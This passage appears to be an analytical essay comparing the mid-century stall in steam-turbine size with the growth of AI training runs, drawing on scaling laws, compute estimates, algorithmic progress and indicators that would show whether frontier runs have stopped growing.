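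AI companies may also agree to hold back. In his November 2026 article, Pachocki proposed that they adopt common limits, based on loss and other measures, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but listed drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. One is that companies might respond by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not capture. A limit on loss would therefore restrain pretraining but not the compute spent on later stages.

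## How much can the turbine case tell us about the future of AI?

The argument from turbines to AI has four steps:

1. A technology improves mainly by growing larger.
2. Its builders take the trend for granted and commit to the next size before they have experience with the last one.
3. Several costs of size rise together.
4. Growth stops within a few years.

Turbines went through all four steps between 1953 and 1973. Nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison between turbines and training runs, so critics have not yet examined the one made here. The most similar work is Raffel's essay *When will language models be good enough?*, which compares language models with airliners.

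### Belief in scale

Electricity became abundant in the United States mainly through larger plants, larger grids and more customers, according to the Institute for Progress' *How to Save America's Transmission System*. Neural networks, the programs behind today's language models, have a similar history, which the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes in *AI's Scale* (2026). For decades these networks did slightly worse than rival methods. Their supporters first blamed the algorithms, then decided that the networks had been too small. In 2012 AlexNet, a network running on two graphics chips in a student's bedroom, easily won the main image-recognition contest. Twelve years later, Meta used 16,384 chips for Llama 3.1.

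OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recalls that its founders had a "like, religious" level of belief that neural networks would keep improving with scale. In 2020 the company's researchers supported this belief with measurements, reporting that predictions improved smoothly as they added parameters, data and compute.

This sounds like Hirsh's account of utility managers who could not imagine the end of progress, but AI developers have been more open about diminishing returns. Altman wrote in 2025 that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into it, so each equal gain requires multiplying the resources by the same factor. He still thought a developer could "spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains".

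Turbine builders and AI developers have relied on formulas with similar gaps. Simpson's three-quarters power law described the purchase price of a turbine-generator but not how often it would break down, and scaling laws describe how well a model predicts text but not what it costs to run.

MacKenzie suggests two reasons why AI companies keep going despite diminishing returns. Many people expect the best model to win most of the market, even if it is only slightly better. Some also hope that small improvements will suddenly produce a much more general intelligence. Utilities had local monopolies, so they had less reason to race, although their engineers competed for prestige. Mark Zuckerberg seems to take a similar pride in size. In July 2025 he posted an image of Meta's planned Hyperion data center laid over Manhattan, covering much of the island.

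Stronger competition makes AI companies more likely to build too much. It could also keep training runs growing well past the point where a utility would have stopped.

### Commitments before experience

Lockwood (2026), an engineer who supported a very large training run at Microsoft, gives the account of AI closest to the turbine story. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* describes how Microsoft built a supercomputer to train GPT-4's successor. The chips were among the first off the production line, and the network cards and packaging were also new, so engineers kept finding undocumented faults. Specialists had to watch the run around the clock and fix the system while it was in use, much as utilities had finished developing their boilers after buying them.

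Lockwood does not name the resulting model, but his dates and prices fit GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 and shut down that July. By then Microsoft was building the next generation of data centers. It had chosen its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in mid-2023, soon after GPT-4 came out, and the site was due to be finished in 2026. In the meantime, OpenAI had found that reasoning models were a cheaper way to improve its models. Lockwood thinks construction continued mostly because of money already spent.

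His evidence is uneven. He describes the talk as a mix of fact, extrapolation and editorial, and he now works for VAST, which sells data systems to AI companies. He infers from release dates and the lack of announcements that OpenAI trained its first reasoning model on an older, smaller machine. He also says that scaling laws failed at this point, but OpenAI's loss figures show that GPT-4.5 predicted text about as well as a scaling law would suggest. It was a disappointing product for its price, though, which is closer to what happened with large turbines. They delivered the promised megawatts, but not at the promised cost.

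### Why a troubled training run does less damage

A turbine has to earn back its cost over about 30 years, and if it is available 73% of the time, its owner loses more than a quarter of its potential output every year. A training run has to finish only once. If its processors do useful work 73% of the time, the run takes 1 ÷ 0.73 = 1.37 times as long as it would if they always did. The developer can then copy the finished model onto any number of machines, and faults in the training cluster don't affect the copies.

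A failed training run also doesn't cut off customers, because they can keep using the previous model. A utility has to replace a lost unit's power within moments, which is why large units needed so much reserve. And software can often keep a training run going when a processor breaks, as it did in the Llama and Gemini runs, but a turbine can't run with a broken rotor.

Larger AI models do have one lasting cost, because every copy needs more chips. Lockwood estimates that one copy of GPT-4.5 needed around 120 chips, compared with eight for GPT-4o. The estimate is rough because it assumes that a 15-fold difference in price reflects the number of chips. The extra chips made GPT-4.5 expensive to use for as long as OpenAI offered it. Developers can avoid some of this cost by training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, which is called distillation. Utilities had no similar way to transfer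 a large turbine's efficiency to a small one.

AI companies can also divide up a large cluster, or use all of it to finish a moderate-sized run quickly. Lockwood's data on about two dozen recent runs suggest that many developers now prefer short runs. In his example, a job that takes a month on 10,000 processors takes three days on 100,000. The cost is about the same, but the developer finds out much sooner if something has gone wrong. Data centers can therefore keep growing even if training runs do not.

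### Gains that do not require a larger run

For turbines, most other improvements depended on size. Roth found that new technology made plants significantly more efficient only to the extent that it allowed larger plants. In AI, by contrast, a large share of recent progress has come without larger training runs.

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Some 2026 Claude models advanced the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, under a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

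His colleague Sam McCandlish thinks progress could speed up even without much larger runs, as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so its figures may not be typical. The 10²⁶ FLOP figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN.

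An independent estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where *k* measures how much extra compute helps and *b* measures the quality of the developer's methods. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three families from Meta, since models in one family share the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

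e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) = 5.9

or about six. The three families gave very different values of *k*, so the plausible range runs from no improvement at all to a factor of 50.

A sixfold gain each year would make a 10²⁶ FLOP run in mid-2026 equivalent to a 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP run a year earlier, which is slightly more compute than Grok 4 used. That is probably too little to explain the performance of the best of Anthropic's smaller models, so Anthropic's methods may have been better than average or improved faster. Grok 4 may also have been a weak standard for comparison. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports suspicions that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had, which would explain why it was not much better than smaller rivals.

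Reinforcement learning is another source of gains. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital. Developers can also have a finished model use more computation on each question by writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On Ho and colleagues' scale, o1-mini, a small model that reasons this way, scored 2.16 at its high setting, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5.

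These methods seem to have sped up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. But a new method may give only one such boost. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread updated since then, nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace just once. OpenAI did so in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, perhaps when each began large-scale reinforcement learning. Turbine designers also had several sources of improvement, including reheat and higher pressure, and eventually used up the cheap gains from all of them.

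### Three different things could stop

A forecast that AI will "hit a wall" could mean that the largest training run stops growing, that the world's total computing stops growing, or that models stop getting more capable. Each has a rough counterpart in the history of electricity.

| What stops | Counterpart in electricity | What happened there | AI by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the largest run | Size of the largest fossil unit | Almost no growth after 1973 | No known run has passed Grok 4 since July 2025 |
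| Growth of total computing | Total electricity use | Grew about 2% a year from 1973 to 2012 | New capacity each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year |
| Gains in capability | Efficiency of the average coal plant | Leveled off around 1960 | Still improving, and faster than before 2024 |

The turbine case is mainly evidence about the size of the largest training run. Electricity use grew 2% a year for 39 years, multiplying by 2.2, and utilities and other producers met that growth without needing a larger fossil unit. They built more units of ordinary size and later turned to gas turbines.

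Turbine efficiency leveled off more than ten years before turbine size did, so the end of growth in size could not have caused the efficiency plateau. A forecast that AI capability will stall because training runs stop growing would need the opposite order. In AI, the record for the largest known training run has not risen, while capability has kept improving.

AI progress could still slow if the largest training run stopped growing for a long time. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, leading models gained about 0.55 points a year, and would have gained about 0.3 if training compute had stayed fixed. The difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 was 0.56 points, a gain that took leading models about a year and would have taken almost two years with fixed compute. Estimates of the fixed-compute rate range from 0.1 to 0.5 points a year, so the same gain could have taken anywhere from 13 months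 to more than five years.

The loss might be larger than this, because some algorithms only help much at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) describes a hypothetical technique that makes a 10²⁰ FLOP training run 1.1 times as efficient and a 10²⁵ FLOP run four times as efficient. If runs stopped growing, techniques that need still larger runs would never become useful. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to account for this. Davidson asks whether AI could speed up its own development without more hardware, and he thinks scale-dependent algorithms probably have only a small effect on that.

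If total computing stopped growing, research would suffer too, since developers test their ideas on the same kinds of chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

rate of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling both inputs doubles the rate. Doubling only the labor, for example by adding AI researchers, raises it by 46%. The exponents are more guesses than measurements, but the model shows why a company might gain more from using its chips for many experiments than for one record training run.

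The total supply of computing power also limits the largest run. According to Epoch AI, the computing power used in leading runs has grown about 2.4-fold a year, compared with 2.3-fold for the world's stock of Nvidia chips. If that stock stopped growing, developers could enlarge their biggest runs only by making them longer or more efficient, or by taking chips from research and customers.

### What one stalled technology can prove

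Turbines are an interesting comparison partly because they stalled. That makes them poor evidence about how often technologies stall.

Suppose 20 technologies once grew as turbines did. If half of them stalled within 20 years, a historian looking for a stalled example would almost certainly find one. If only a tenth did, the chance of finding at least one would still be

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

The historian's success would therefore barely help distinguish between the two rates. If the historian instead picked a technology at random, it would be five times as likely to have stalled under the higher rate as under the lower one.

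Raffel's comparison has the same weakness, because he also chose a technology whose outcome he already knew. He points out that airliners still look much like the 747 about 60 years later, because supersonic flight costs too much for the time it saves, and wonders whether language models will follow a similar path. His example does add a different mechanism, in which customers decide that further improvement is not worth the price.

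Offshore wind turbines showed some of the same warning signs but had not stalled. *Offshore wind turbines are growing larger. How big is too big?* (2023) reports that industry observers worried manufacturers were releasing huge new models before anyone had tested them in real use. A fair study would choose cases by signs like these, including rapid growth and early commitments, and only then check how many had stopped growing.

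Even the turbine history supports different conclusions depending on which years are considered. The size record rose sixfold after State Line 1 had held it for 24 years, a pause that could have led an observer in 1950 to conclude that growth was over. The largest known AI training run has held its record for only 17 months, although the record would have risen almost tenfold in that time if it had kept growing fivefold a year.

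The turbine case shows that a technology can stop growing within a few years of its fastest growth, even when its builders are skilled and have plans for larger machines. It also suggests that increasing time lost to breakdowns may be an early warning sign, since large units were losing more time to them well before utilities stopped ordering bigger ones.

### Signs that would count for or against a stall

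Some of the most useful evidence could arrive within the next two years.

- **A run above 10²⁷ FLOP.** One by the end of 2027 would show that the current pause was temporary. If none had appeared by the end of 2028, lack of hardware would be a poor excuse, because the New Carlisle site alone is already large enough.
- **More models like GPT-4.5.** One oversized model that its maker soon withdrew may just be a bad project. Similar failures at several companies, with smaller models doing better each time, would look much more like the large turbine units of the late 1960s.
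- **The length of runs.** A stricter estimate from Epoch AI than the one-year limit puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months, which leading runs would reach around 2027. That alone would slow growth but not stop it. A general move to runs of a few days would be a stronger sign that developers had lost interest in size.
- **Orders for chips and data centers.** A fall in orders would threaten total computing as well as the largest run. MacKenzie doubts that spending would decline gently as each new model became a little more disappointing. Fear of missing out keeps investors in the market, he argues, until some small event scares them. If spending collapsed for financial reasons, it would be hard to tell whether larger runs had also reached a technical limit, as it was for turbines after 1973.
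- **Capability at a fixed run size.** If runs stopped growing and gains fell from 0.55 to about 0.3 points a year, the estimate by Ho and colleagues would have passed a good test. Gains close to zero would mean that algorithms depend on larger runs far more than the estimate assumes.

The latest evidence on capability counts against a stall. Anthropic's charts include an unreleased model from November 2026 with a much lower loss and a clear jump in capability over Claude Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). But loss and capability do not always improve together. METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times as fast, with a range of four to ten, and Radar Digital notes that measures of capability have not sped up to match.

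Part of the difficulty is that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A capability index could therefore flatten because its tests have become too easy, even while models are still improving.

Secrecy makes the size of the largest run just as hard to track. Kaplan says that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high, so outsiders might not know whether a new run had set a record. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* partly addresses this by reporting how the company divides its compute and how much of its research is done by AI. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators check such figures. If other companies did the same, outsiders could tell whether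 a company had stopped enlarging its runs because it lacked chips or because it had found a better use for them.

They would also need to know about any agreed limits. If companies adopted the common thresholds that Pachocki proposes, the largest run might stop growing while larger ones were still affordable and worthwhile.
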